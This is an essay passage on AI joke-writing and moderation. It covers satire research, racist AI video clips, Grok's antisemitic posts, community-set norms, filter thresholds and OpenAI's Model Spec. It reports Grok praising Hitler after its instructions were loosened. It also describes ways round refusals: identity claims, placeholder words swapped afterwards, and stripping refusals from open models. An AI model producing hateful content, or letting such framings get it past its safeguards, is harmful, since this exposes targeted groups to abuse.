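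Jokes meant to mock racism run the same risk. *Savage or satire* (Miller, O'Dea and colleagues, 2019) compared reactions to jokes that belittle racial groups and jokes that attack racism, in three studies with 204, 134 and 200 participants. People who generally notice racial prejudice found the anti-racist jokes funnier and better understood their purpose. People who scored higher on a measure of modern racism found them less funny and understood their purpose less well.

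Who seems to be telling a joke also affects how people interpret it. Coolidge, in *Subversive or sexist*, digitally altered recordings of jokes about gender so that listeners heard them in a man's or a woman's voice. The 238 participants were more likely to label a joke disparaging in the male voice and subversive in the female one. They mistook jokes against sexism for sexist jokes more often than the reverse, and rated the two kinds about equally offensive. Listeners confused the two even when they could hear the speaker, so it is unsurprising that classifiers given only the words do too.

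This research weakens the assumption that a joke is safe because its writer means well, but it doesn't justify a ban on satire. A filter that blocked every joke a bigot might enjoy would have blocked *All in the Family*, limiting what everyone could watch because the least perceptive viewers might misread it.

### Racist videos and a chatbot's antisemitic posts

Google released Veo 3, which makes short videos from written instructions, on 20 May 2025. By 1 July, Richards (2025), in *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, had found many racist comic clips on TikTok, apparently made with it. Richards works for Media Matters, a group that monitors the American media. Most of the clips used old stereotypes about black people, and others mocked Asian, Jewish or Latin American people. One had 14.2 million views. Even a joke with a tiny effect on the average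 viewer could matter with an audience of that size.

The closest thing to evidence of the permission that Ford and Ferguson described is in the comments under some of the clips. Viewers spelled out the racist message and agreed with it, and one such comment had over 2,000 likes. These viewers may already have held racist views, but the theory is about people who are already prejudiced.

By the end of the year, the genre had become a source of income. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) reports that platforms such as TikTok let users earn money from the reactions their videos attract. Rianna Walcott, a researcher on race and technology, told Axios that such content "just has to generate viewership". Some clips showed invented black women boasting about abusing food benefits. OECD's *Fox News Spreads Misinformation After Airing Racist AI-Generated SNAP Videos* (2025) records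 that Fox News presented such videos as real and later issued a correction. Part of the harm in that case came from deception, which is absent when everyone recognises a joke as a joke.

More recently, plainly fictional animated clips starring fruit and vegetables spread sexist and racist stereotypes to millions of people and made money for their creators, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* (2026).

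These videos appeared despite rules against such content. Google's policy forbade hate speech, OpenAI's video app Sora banned slurs, and TikTok prohibited content that dehumanises racial groups. The cases are therefore evidence that filters and moderation failed, but they can't show how much worse looser filters would be. They do show that people want such material and will produce it in bulk once it is cheap to make.

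The chatbot Grok is a better example of what can happen when a company loosens its restrictions. Elon Musk owns both its developer, xAI, and the social network X, where Grok replies to users in public. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI instructed the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and praising Hitler.

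xAI blamed a different change, saying that "deprecated code" in an update had made Grok susceptible to what users were posting on X, including extremist views, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was active for 16 hours, and the underlying model was not at fault, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*. Czopek thinks that Grok's instructions and the material it drew on both probably contributed. Outsiders can't separate the two, so we can't conclude that permission to be politically incorrect caused the incident by itself. If xAI is right about the model, though, a small change to the surrounding software made a usable chatbot praise Hitler.

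### When a writing tool becomes a publisher

Comedians can fairly reply that a chatbot which helps with a draft has not published anything. A word processor doesn't check a novelist's villains, and the workshop comedians wanted to explore bad material before deciding what to keep. The force of this reply depends on what happens between the draft and the audience. A rough way to compare cases is to multiply four quantities:

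hostile exposures = *N* × *h* × *r* × *a*,

where *N* is the number of jokes the model writes, *h* is the share that are hostile, *r* is the share of the hostile ones that somebody releases, and *a* is the average audience for each. These are invented figures for one month:

| | Jokes written | Hostile | Hostile jokes released | Audience for each | Hostile exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedian | 200 | 5% | 1 in 20 | 80 | 40 |
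| Automatic account | 30,000 | 0.1% | All | 2,000 | 60,000 |

The automatic account's model writes hostile jokes at one-fiftieth the rate of the comedian's, yet the account exposes people to them 1,500 times as often. A company that set the same filter for both would either allow the account too much or restrict the comedian for no good reason.

Grok on X was closer to the automatic account. It wrote and posted its replies without an editor, so xAI cannot defend itself by distinguishing a writing tool from a publisher. The company first responded by adding a check before publication. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Such a check could be strict without affecting what the same model writes in a private draft.

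This division of labour works only if the publisher does its part. A user can copy a private draft into a TikTok video in a minute, and TikTok's rules did not stop the clips that Richards found from collecting millions of views. The maker of a writing tool can reasonably say that TikTok should have removed them, but that does little for the people in the jokes. This defence is also less convincing when the maker could have predicted the misuse, as with a cheap generator of clips the right length for TikTok.

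The claim that writers edit before they perform is most convincing for professional comedians. They tell their jokes under their own names to audiences who can heckle, and they can lose work over a cruel joke. A teenager who forwards a chatbot's joke to a group of friends has none of these reasons to hesitate, and the research on teenagers suggests that someone in the group may be upset without showing it.

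Editing can also make things worse, because a human in the loop protects the public only when that person wants to avoid doing harm. The people who posted racist clips for money chose to release whatever drew the most reactions, so for them *r* is higher for hostile material than for harmless material.

### Hostile jokes that contain no slurs

Another reply is that strict filters don't stop the worst jokes. Schmid (2023), in *Humorous hate speech on social media*, explains that people often express hatred through indirect, legal jokes, which platforms struggle to remove. Her studies suggest that humour also hides the hostility from people. She interviewed 41 social media users while they looked at hateful memes, then ran an experiment in which 65 participants were less likely to judge hateful memes hostile when the memes were also humorous. All 41 interviewees were white, so members of the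 mocked groups might have noticed more of the hostility.

The cartoon fruit and vegetables are an extreme case, since a clip can convey a racist stereotype without showing a person. Sora's ban on slurs would not block such a clip. The Twitch audit found that text moderation had the same weakness, even at the strictest setting.

The reply shows that a stricter filter doesn't necessarily protect people better, but it does not justify switching filters off. A filter that misses veiled hate may still stop crude abuse, which is the easiest kind to produce and which anyone can understand. People who have to disguise a slur to get it past a filter will also probably produce less hate than people who can ask for it directly.

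Filtering by words may push satirists towards jokes that are easier to misread. *Does it Reinforce or Ridicule?*, a thesis on memes about Asian, Hispanic, Irish and white people, found that viewers were more likely to think a joke was undermining a stereotype when it exaggerated the stereotype and stated it openly. A comedian who doesn't want the audience to side with the bigot, as some viewers did with Archie Bunker, therefore has reason to make the bigotry blatant and absurd. A word-based filter would probably give that version the highest hate score, and might pass a subtler draft that more of the audience would take at face value.

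## Involving comedians and communities in setting the boundaries

Comedians spend much of their careers learning how different audiences take the same joke. Mirowski and colleagues end their workshop study by suggesting that chatbots should draw on this knowledge, and that comedians should get some control over the chatbots in return.

The researchers make three recommendations. Artists should help to build models that suit an intended audience rather than everyone, perhaps by adapting an openly published model. Models should take account of the context of a performance, and artists should decide how to moderate their output. Comedians should own the tools and control how others collect their material for training, with clear records of where the data came from. The researchers call these "thorny open questions" and leave the details to readers.

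Comedians with some technical help could adapt an open model without permission, but they would need OpenAI's agreement to change how ChatGPT moderates its answers. A company that has already trained on their jokes has little commercial reason to hand over control of its data.

### One standard for everyone

In 2021, a team at Anthropic proposed that a general-purpose assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, which the team thought covered most of what users want. Mirowski and colleagues object that the team discussed conflicts between these criteria but not disagreements between societies about what each one means. They criticise the resulting global alignment, in which developers train one model to follow one set of norms meant to suit users everywhere.

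The criticism is most convincing for harmlessness. An insult that a deaf comedian's friends enjoy at their club night could upset a deaf employee at an office party, so no single rating of the line can be right for both. A company that has to pick one will sensibly pick the rating for the office party. Honesty is less of a problem. The researchers point out that creative writers may not want an honest chatbot, but a chatbot that drafts a comedian's tall story about her mother is no more lying than a novelist is.

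Mirowski and colleagues accept that a global standard helps to prevent harm and that giving a small community this responsibility is risky. They still prefer community-based alignment, which adapts a model to norms that a community sets for itself. When the community consists of the artists who use the model, this becomes artist-centred alignment. Neither approach has to replace the global standard completely, since a company could forbid threats and harassment everywhere and let communities decide about insults, stereotypes and dark subjects, where context matters most.

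### From a panel to a working model

If some deaf comedians want a model to help them write for deaf audiences, they first have to decide who sits on the panel that sets its norms. Deaf performers, deaf audiences and sign-language interpreters may want different things, and comedians who dislike AI may not want to take part.

*Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to try out public participation in AI. One of them, Inclusive AI, consulted disabled people in the United States and people from the global south in discussions moderated by a chatbot. Satisfaction with the voting methods differed between people who did and didn't trust AI beforehand, but not significantly between the two groups consulted. If a panel is meant to include comedians who are sceptical of AI, it should probably have a human moderator.

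The panel then needs examples to judge. Another of the ten projects, Case Law for AI, starts from a specific situation and varies the details. In one case, a guest has outstayed his welcome in a flat, and the variations change where the flat is or how long he has been there. A comedy panel could do the same with a joke, changing who tells it, who is listening and whether anyone is filming.

Panellists should also use the chatbot before they discuss it. Moats and Ganguly asked teachers in Kolkata to try writing quizzes with ChatGPT, and expected them to complain that the questions were too Western. The teachers were more worried that students across the country would learn to predict the questions. Comedians might likewise care less about refusals than about the chatbot giving everyone the same joke.

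The panel can record its decisions as ratings or as written rules. Ratings are quick to collect and easy to train on, but they leave out the reasons. People can inspect rules, provided they are specific. *C3AI* (2025) summarises research showing that a few general principles are enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones give better control over the details of its behaviour. A chatbot could hardly tell from "Be respectful about disability" whether to use the old insult. A more useful rule would be "You may use this word if the writer is deaf and the show is for a deaf audience."

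The cheapest way to adapt the model is to put the rules and some examples into its instructions. The comedians could also train it further on the panel's judgements. Mirowski and colleagues note that this is already possible with many commercial and open models. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes another method, Modular Pluralism, which connects small models representing particular communities to a general model. Developers can add a new community's model without retraining the general model.

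Training a model on a comedian's finished jokes may not help. The model in *HumorGen* got worse when its developers tried this, and it started producing riddles that began "Why did". Whichever method the comedians choose, a separate moderation classifier could still block the result unless the company that runs it cooperates.

Testing should use jokes the panel has not discussed and count both the hostile jokes the filter lets through and the acceptable ones it blocks. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a test of health chatbots in which community members and medical experts jointly created the categories and judgements. Comedians and deaf audience members could share the work in the same way.

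Finally, somebody has to hear appeals, both from writers whose jokes the model refused and from people hurt by jokes it wrote. A comedian due on stage in an hour can't wait for a ruling, so appeals would mainly improve the next version. Panellists who did not make the original decision should hear each appeal and add the outcome to the collection of examples.

### Trials with the public and with minority groups

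Researchers have tried most of these steps, though not with comedians. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance it by race with the survey company's tools. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275.

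To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike. There turned out to be two, and a statement's score was the product of their levels of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement supported by 90 per cent of each group scores 0.81. One supported by everyone in group A but only 40 per cent of group B scores 0.40, even if group A is much larger. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, down to a score of about 0.72.

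Multiplying the two groups' approval rates stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and that description is fair where small minorities are concerned. If 90 per cent of each group supports "Never joke about disability", the statement scores 0.81 and becomes a rule, even if the thousand participants include 50 disabled comedians who all voted against it. Counting those 50 as a separate group would reduce the score to zero. But then every small group would have a veto, including one that wanted to stop disabled comedians joking about themselves.

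Huang and colleagues rewrote the chosen statements as instructions and used them in constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers against written principles. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* also points out.

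These results do not suggest that the public's rules would make a chatbot better at comedy. When the researchers complained to both models about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line, a common subject in stand-up, the public's model replied, "Let's give each other the benefit of the doubt". It also seems to have declined to give opinions on political questions more often than the other model.

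Minority groups may not ask for looser filters. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, recruited as women or as African American, Latino or Southeast Asian people. Participants, paid $75 an hour, discussed sample conversations in which a chatbot's answers were neither clearly acceptable nor clearly toxic. The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules and compared them with the rules behind three companies' chatbots. Preventing harm made up 11 per cent of the participants' rules and 31 to 73 per cent of the companies'. Participants put more weight on impartiality, which was missing from two of the companies' sets.

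Less promisingly for comedians, all four communities also wanted the chatbot to avoid making harmful generalisations about groups or expressing opinions, and stand-up relies heavily on both. The participants were thinking about a chatbot that answers questions in its own voice, and the study did not ask them about scripts for a performer. A company that applied their rules to comedy could make its chatbot stricter while truthfully saying that it had consulted minorities.

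*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that avoids settling on one set of rules. It learns to predict how each rater would judge a comment. A moderator chooses the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men, and the system selects matching raters and combines their predicted verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error in predicting a rater's judgement was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier was particularly inaccurate for black raters, with an error of 1.12, which the jury system reduced to 0.65.

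Eighteen moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit composed juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries that the researchers could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the original raters, and using these juries changed 14 per cent of the verdicts. This shows that choosing the raters is a decision about content, which companies usually make without telling anyone. The experiment can't show whether the new verdicts were better, since the jurors disagree about the right answer.

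In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities, who supplied 132 examples of culturally insensitive speech and explained what was wrong with them. For each new text, the researchers' system looked up relevant examples and explanations and added them to GPT-4's instructions. The responses became more accurate about the context. Fifteen people from majority and minority communities then judged how useful the responses were, and their opinions differed by ethnicity but not by religion. With so few people, the lack of a difference by religion is weak evidence that religion doesn't matter.

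This is the most practical model for a small group of comedians, because 22 people could improve an existing chatbot without retraining it. But Das and colleagues' participants were teaching the chatbot to detect more offence, so comedians would also need to supply examples that look offensive but aren't.

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) comes closest to having a panel of humour professionals, with judgements from Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of The New Yorker, and several other experts. They ranked humour, but even the funniest joke on the list may be one that a chatbot shouldn't write.

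### Five jokes and eight comedians

In a hypothetical example, a panel of eight disabled comedians, four deaf and four wheelchair users, decides whether a chatbot may write five jokes for a late show at a disability arts festival. The table shows how many panellists would allow each joke and the result under three voting rules. "Consensus" multiplies the two groups' levels of agreement and requires a product of at least 0.72, as in the American trial. "Those affected" counts only the panellists whose disability features in the joke.

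| Joke | Deaf, of 4 | Wheelchair users, of 4 | Majority of all 8 | Consensus | Those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deaf woman mocks hearing people who shout at her slowly | 4 | 4 | Allow | Allow (1.00) | Allow |
| A wheelchair user says his wife married him for the parking | 4 | 3 | Allow | Allow (0.75) | Allow |
| A deaf woman calls herself by an old insult for deaf people | 3 | 1 | Block | Block (0.19) | Allow |
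| A deaf man plays a boss who calls disabled staff lazy | 2 | 3 | Allow | Block (0.38) | Allow |
| A hearing man says his deaf wife is ideal because she can't hear him snore | 1 | 4 | Allow | Block (0.25) | Block |

The voting rule determines whether three of the five jokes are allowed. Everyone on the panel is disabled, but wheelchair users are outsiders to a joke about deafness. A simple majority stops a deaf woman from using a word that most of the deaf panellists would let her use, and it allows a hearing man's joke that most of them dislike.

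The panellists' reasons might be more useful than their votes. Perhaps the deaf comedian who objected to the insult would accept it at a deaf club but not in front of a mixed audience. The three who voted against the lazy-staff routine might like it on stage but fear that somebody will post the boss's lines without the ending. The organisers could then label the routine suitable for a live show but not for a short clip. A chatbot could follow that rule only with information about where the routine would be used, which is why the recommendation about context matters.

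Some disagreements will remain after everyone has explained their reasons. The wheelchair user who rejected the parking joke may be tired of audiences assuming that nobody would marry him for any other reason. Real communities are divided too, as the low agreement among people judging slurs against their own groups showed. Such disagreement is a good reason to leave some choices to individual writers and not to present a panel's verdict as the view of disabled people. It is a weaker reason for having no panel, because the company's present filter already blocks or allows the disputed jokes without taking anyone's reasons into account.

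### Who gets a seat

Eight people are also too few to speak for everyone. If 60 per cent of disabled comedians would accept a joke, a random panel of eight would fail to give it a majority about 41 per cent of the time. With 100 panellists the figure is about 3 per cent, but it would be hard to find 100 disabled comedians, let alone choose them at random. Volunteers are likely to have more free time and stronger opinions than those who don't volunteer.

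Moats and Ganguly reply that participants need not be statistically representative. They could be people whom a community has chosen to speak for it and who have a stake in the result. This argument is persuasive for a model that comedians are free not to use. A deaf comedian who dislikes the panel's norms can use something else, and her colleagues can vote for different panellists next year. The argument is less persuasive if a company applies the panel's decisions to every user of a general chatbot, since most of them never chose the panel and may not know it exists.

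Comedians are also often not the people they joke about. A comedian with no disability has a professional interest in keeping jokes about disability available and suffers little of any harm they cause. Even a disabled comedian's interests differ from those of a disabled teenager whose classmates repeat the joke at school. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that comedians share some values that would restrain them, such as not harming or losing the audience. But a comedian can keep an audience happy with jokes about people who aren't in it.

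Some seats on a comedy panel should go to people who don't perform but belong to the group a joke concerns. Gordon and colleagues describe juries in which six members are permanent and the other six change with the subject, so that more women, for example, judge a comment about sexual harassment. A comedy panel could keep six comedians and add six people from the relevant group. The comedians would be better at telling whether an audience will see through a bigoted character, and the others would know more about what happens when an audience takes the character seriously.

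Including comedians won't necessarily make the rules more permissive. In *Not Human, Funnier*, a study that built an AI stand-up act, one full-time comedian in Hong Kong said he had stopped making fun of people's poor English because it was "kind of bullying". The researchers turned such advice into fixed instructions for the AI to favour jokes about itself and target powerful institutions instead of vulnerable groups.

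### When the machine tells the joke

A chatbot can't be deaf, black or gay, so even a perfectly informed one would be an outsider when it used a reclaimed slur. Mirowski and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. Comedians can get away with offensive language partly because they belong to the group they joke about and answer to their audience, and a model does neither. They also quote earlier researchers who doubted that users would accept reclaimed terms from a model.

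The best argument for letting a writing tool draft jokes that contain insults is that the comedian tells them. One workshop participant said of such material that "the responsibility for what we do with that material is on me". A deaf comedian who uses an insult in her act will say it herself, and her audience will judge her for it. It matters much less who typed the first draft, although she may still dislike seeing a company's software produce the word. A sensible rule might let the chatbot write the word in her script but never call her by it.

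The reply fails when the machine itself performs the joke. *Not Human, Funnier* gives some idea of how audiences react. Thirty-two people, aged 19 to 31, watched two online AI comedy shows of 7 to 12 minutes each, in random order. In one, the AI joked about being a machine, such as by describing sleep as "defrag and reboot". In the other, it told more ordinary jokes, including one about going out for milk and coming home with 37 other items. On average, participants rated the show about being a machine 4.89 for humour and the ordinary one 3.72.

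The difference may have little to do with the AI's identity. The machine act was also written from detailed instructions about structure, timing and comic technique, while the ordinary act came from a short request for a talk-show script. Several participants praised the pauses or complained that the ordinary act gave them no time to laugh.

In the discussions afterwards, participants said they enjoyed the AI's jokes about its own limitations until it started complaining about being overworked. They also accepted jokes about general human failings, such as claiming to want meaningful connections and then spending four hours on the phone. But they considered jokes about whole social groups unacceptable. One participant was uneasy with jokes about men or women, another thought fat men might be hurt, and a third worried that the AI would repeat prejudices it had learned from the internet.

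These comments come from a few members of a small, young and predominantly Asian audience. The researchers did not have the AI and a human tell the same joke about a group, so the study can't show that audiences hold machines to a stricter standard. But the reactions fit the view that people forgive identity jokes more readily when the speaker is joking about herself. The only identity a machine can joke about as its own is being a machine, and the act was funniest when it did that. Companies therefore have a reason to let a chatbot write a Muslim comedian's routine about fasting while discouraging it from performing one as its own.

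### Voices, data and pay

A model that can write convincingly for a minority comedian can also imitate her voice for other people. One participant in the study by Mirowski and colleagues asked, "Should this AI be able to completely replicate a black comedic voice?" and thought that doing so would soon become cultural appropriation. Another objected that Sarah Silverman had spent years developing a voice that anyone could now request from a chatbot.

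Asking a model to imitate a comedian takes very little effort. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) generated jokes in the personas of 50 famous comedians, including Whoopi Goldberg, Chris Rock and Richard Pryor. Pryor died in 2005, so nobody could have consulted him.

Workshop participants suggested licensing agreements that pay comedians for the use of their work, similar to those in the music industry. This would solve part of the problem, but a comedian can license only her own act. Nobody owns a black comic voice in general, so nobody can sell the right to imitate one. If a panel claimed to sell that right, the people it had left out would quickly object.

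A community can reduce the problem by supplying judgements instead of material. A panel could teach a chatbot that a deaf comedian may mock hearing people by providing its decision and some examples written for the purpose, without handing over recordings of the panellists' acts. The model would probably be less funny as a result. One workshop participant conceded that chatbots wouldn't work as well without copyrighted writing. That may suit comedians who want a tool that stays within their boundaries but prefer to write the jokes themselves.

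Artists could also have greater ownership. Ubuntu-AI, another project that Moats and Ganguly review, designed an image generator with artists in Africa. The artists would consent to the use of their work, and the system would trace each new image to the artists it drew on so that they could receive credit or payment. Tracing a joke would be harder, because comedians have reworked the same premises for generations and often disagree about who used one first.

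The remaining objection is that companies will use consultation to get valuable work cheaply. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participation can be extractive, meaning it mostly benefits the developer. The studies paid participants reasonably well. At the 2023 workshops' rate of £300 per person, an eight-person panel would cost £2,400 a session, a trivial sum for any company that makes a leading chatbot. But a fee for one afternoon is less generous if the company keeps using the panel's judgements for years.

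Money also doesn't give participants power. OpenAI gave each of its ten teams $100,000, but the results were not binding, and many teams felt the company wasn't very interested in them. Marci Harris, of the civic technology group POPVOX, called consultation with nothing at stake "market research". Comedians could ask a company to commit in advance either to adopt a panel's decisions or to publish its reasons for rejecting them.

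Comedians on the panel could also insist on being able to leave and withdraw their examples. If a chatbot looks up the panel's examples each time it writes, as in the Bangladeshi trial, a comedian who falls out with the company can have hers deleted, and the chatbot will stop using them. If the company has trained the model on her examples, it may have to retrain the model to remove their influence.

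## Giving writers control over the filter

A comedian who doesn't want to wait for a panel to meet can sometimes adjust the filter herself, or ask a technically minded friend to do it. Her options depend on which part of the system is blocking the joke. A more lenient moderation classifier won't help if the chatbot itself refuses to write it, and no setting can supply material that was missing from the model's training data.

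### Moving the threshold

A theatre company that builds its own writing app on a commercial model can choose the score at which the app blocks a text. Google's developer interface for its Gemini models, for example, has separate settings for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. People who use an ordinary chatbot app get the settings its maker chose.

Suppose the deaf comedian's joke with the old insult in it scores 0.6 for hate. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the joke and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. But the company can't move the threshold for one joke, so everything else that scores between 0.5 and 0.8 gets through too. These are invented figures for a thousand drafts:

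| Hate score | Acceptable drafts | Hateful drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 860 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 30 |
| Above 0.8 | 5 | 35 |

Raising the threshold releases 60 acceptable drafts, including hers, but also 30 hateful ones, which increases the number of hateful drafts that get through from 10 to 40. One of them might be a hearing man's routine about how stupid deaf people are, which scored 0.7 because he avoided the obvious words.

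If *b* is the cost of blocking an acceptable draft and *h* is the cost of passing a hateful one, the change is worth making when

60*b* > 30*h*,

which means when passing a hateful draft is less than twice as bad as blocking an acceptable one. The higher threshold is clearly better for a comedian who reads every draft before anyone else does, and probably worse for an app that posts its jokes automatically.

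The company could also change the threshold for one category at a time. A higher threshold for violence would allow the bit about the fire alarm, and the main risk is letting through some extra slapstick. Her insult is a harder case because a higher threshold for hate could also let through the hearing man's routine.

### Writing the policy

Moving a threshold changes how confident the classifier must be before it blocks a text, but it doesn't change what counts as hate. To change that, the company needs a model that lets it supply its own definition. OpenAI released one in October 2025 called gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. A developer gives it a written policy and a text, and it returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

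A policy for the deaf club night might allow the insult when a deaf performer uses it about herself or her friends, allow jokes about hearing people, and block jokes whose whole point is that deaf people are stupid. The app could also give the model information about who is performing and for whom.

A policy written to allow identity-based humour may also let through jokes the company wants to block. When researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was acceptable, it mostly flagged less of everything. The theatre company should therefore test its policy on both jokes it wants to allow and jokes it wants to block, perhaps twenty of each. Suppose the old policy passes 8 of the wanted jokes and 3 of the unwanted ones. If the new policy passes 17 and 4, the filter has become better at telling them apart. If it passes 17 and 12, the company could have got a similar result by raising the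 threshold for blocking.

The policy governs only the checking model, so the chatbot that writes the jokes still follows its own training and its maker's rules.

### What OpenAI leaves to the user

OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec, and a rule's rank determines who can change it. The October 2025 edition had five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules applied to everyone. OpenAI could vary system rules between products or age groups. Developers and users could override the lower levels, and a hint was enough to override a guideline. For instance, a user who asked for a realistic pirate had implicitly asked for swearing.

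| Subject | Level | Who could change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content about protected groups, including slurs | Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrote the Spec |
| Erotica and extreme gore | System | OpenAI |
| Gratuitous abuse of individuals | User | A developer or user who asked explicitly |
| Swearing | Guideline | A developer or user, even by implication |

Under these rules, the chatbot should have sworn once it was told about an adult comedy night, and it should have written a savage roast of the club's promoter when explicitly asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a short and balding computer science professor asks the chatbot to roast him. The approved answer mocks his height and hairline, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. But disability is a protected characteristic, and the rule on hateful content covers insults even when people request them about themselves, so a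 deaf professor could not count on getting jokes about his deafness.

The exceptions are also narrower for identity than for sex. The rule on erotica and gore had an exception for artistic contexts, while the rule on hate allowed references to hateful content only "from an objective point of view", in critical, analytical or educational contexts. In OpenAI's example, the chatbot may quote an antisemitic slogan if it labels the quotation as propaganda and explains the harm, but not without critical framing, which a comedian playing a bigot leaves out on purpose.

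Models may not apply such rules exactly as written. In the joke experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o refused far fewer jokes about black people when told the speaker was black. So it can be worth telling a chatbot who is speaking, even if the written rule has no exception based on the speaker's identity.

Under another rule, the chatbot should translate, shorten or correct text that the user supplies, even if it would not normally write such text itself, provided that it adds nothing new of the forbidden kind. OpenAI reasons that rewording something the user already has does little extra harm. This exception seems to cover the rule on hate, which is listed among the rules for sensitive content. The deaf comedian could then type out her joke, insult included, and ask for a tighter version. She could not leave a blank and ask the chatbot to fill in the insult, but she could have it write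 the routine with "idiot" and change the word afterwards. Changing a word doesn't help when the chatbot refuses to write a joke on that premise.

### The revision of October 2026

Mowshowitz compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and that the two documents were similar in philosophy and practice. Users therefore probably still cannot override the rule on hateful content.

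The revision may do more to stop models from softening material without telling the writer. OpenAI now warns that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. It says the model should raise overlooked consequences and let the user choose. One workshop participant found that the chatbot had taken out gay slang. If models followed OpenAI's advice, a comedian whose show depended on that language would instead get a question about it, or perhaps a warning.

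OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A comedian who asks for something crude and bad-tempered should therefore meet less resistance on grounds of taste. Newsroom America reports that another new default is to follow relevant social norms. Its effect on comedy depends on whose norms the model considers relevant. Much of what is acceptable at a late comedy club show is unacceptable in an office, and a model that doesn't know where the joke will be told may well assume an office setting.

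Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases, which largely make up identity-based humour. OpenAI also admits that the models in use do not yet fully follow the Spec, as KIberblick notes, so a writer still has to try a request to find out what happens.

Developers can add their own restrictions. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI trusted competition to deal with excessively strict ones, since users could switch to another app. This is optimistic for comedians, because an app that sells mainly to offices would lose few customers by refusing every joke about disability and might even attract some.

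### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Under the January 2026 version, users can ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback, and businesses that build on Claude can widen or narrow some of its defaults. Much of the rest depends on Claude's judgement. A comedian can explain her act and may get a more sensible answer than a fixed rule would allow, but she can't look up whether Claude will write a particular joke.

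Google's policy has the artistic exception that OpenAI's 2025 rule on hate lacked, but Google decides when it applies, and users cannot switch it on. The filter thresholds in Google's developer interface may be more useful to a theatre company, because it can change them without persuading anyone that its show is art. Changing them doesn't suspend Google's policy, so a joke that the theatre company's settings let through could still break the rules.

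### Adult modes

After OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users asked for a "grown-up mode". The company said it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that OpenAI then postponed the feature several times and had no launch date by September 2026. Adults who asked for erotic material still faced the usual limits.

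Age checks have arrived anyway, but to restrict teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a more protected version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026. The company automatically moves users into it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. If the software treats juvenile humour as a sign of age, it could mistake an adult comedian for a teenager.

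An adult mode would help the four workshop participants who couldn't get sexually suggestive material. It would do much less for identity jokes, because a user's age doesn't show whether she is, for example, deaf. OpenAI also put slurs at the root level in 2025, above the rules it varies by age. An adult mode built on that hierarchy would be more likely to let a comedian write an explicit sex scene between two gay men than to let her include a slur they use for each other.

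### Running a model at home

Writers get the most control by downloading an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can run it without a moderation classifier, write whatever instructions they like, and train it further so that it refuses less. The maker also can't suddenly change how their copy behaves, as companies have done with commercial chatbots.

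She can't easily change what the model was trained on, so a version with no refusals may still write jokes about hearing aids from a hearing person's point of view. The best open models are also some months behind the best commercial ones. Removing the refusals also removes any protection they gave other people, unless she replaces it with a policy of her own.

### False claims and technical skill

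Anyone can falsely tell a chatbot that he is a comedian. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI uses the risk of such false claims to justify a restriction on tailored political persuasion. In its example, a user describes himself as a father interested in AI policy and asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The chatbot should not tailor its arguments to him, because people could otherwise get round the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

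Lying to the chatbot is a less serious problem for most jokes than for targeted persuasion, because somebody who lies to get a joke with a slur in it already knows the slur, but might struggle to write persuasion designed for his neighbour. For jokes, the chatbot mainly adds quantity, as the makers of racist video clips discovered. A company could therefore accept an unverified claim for a few private drafts and be stricter with an account that requests five hundred jokes in a morning.

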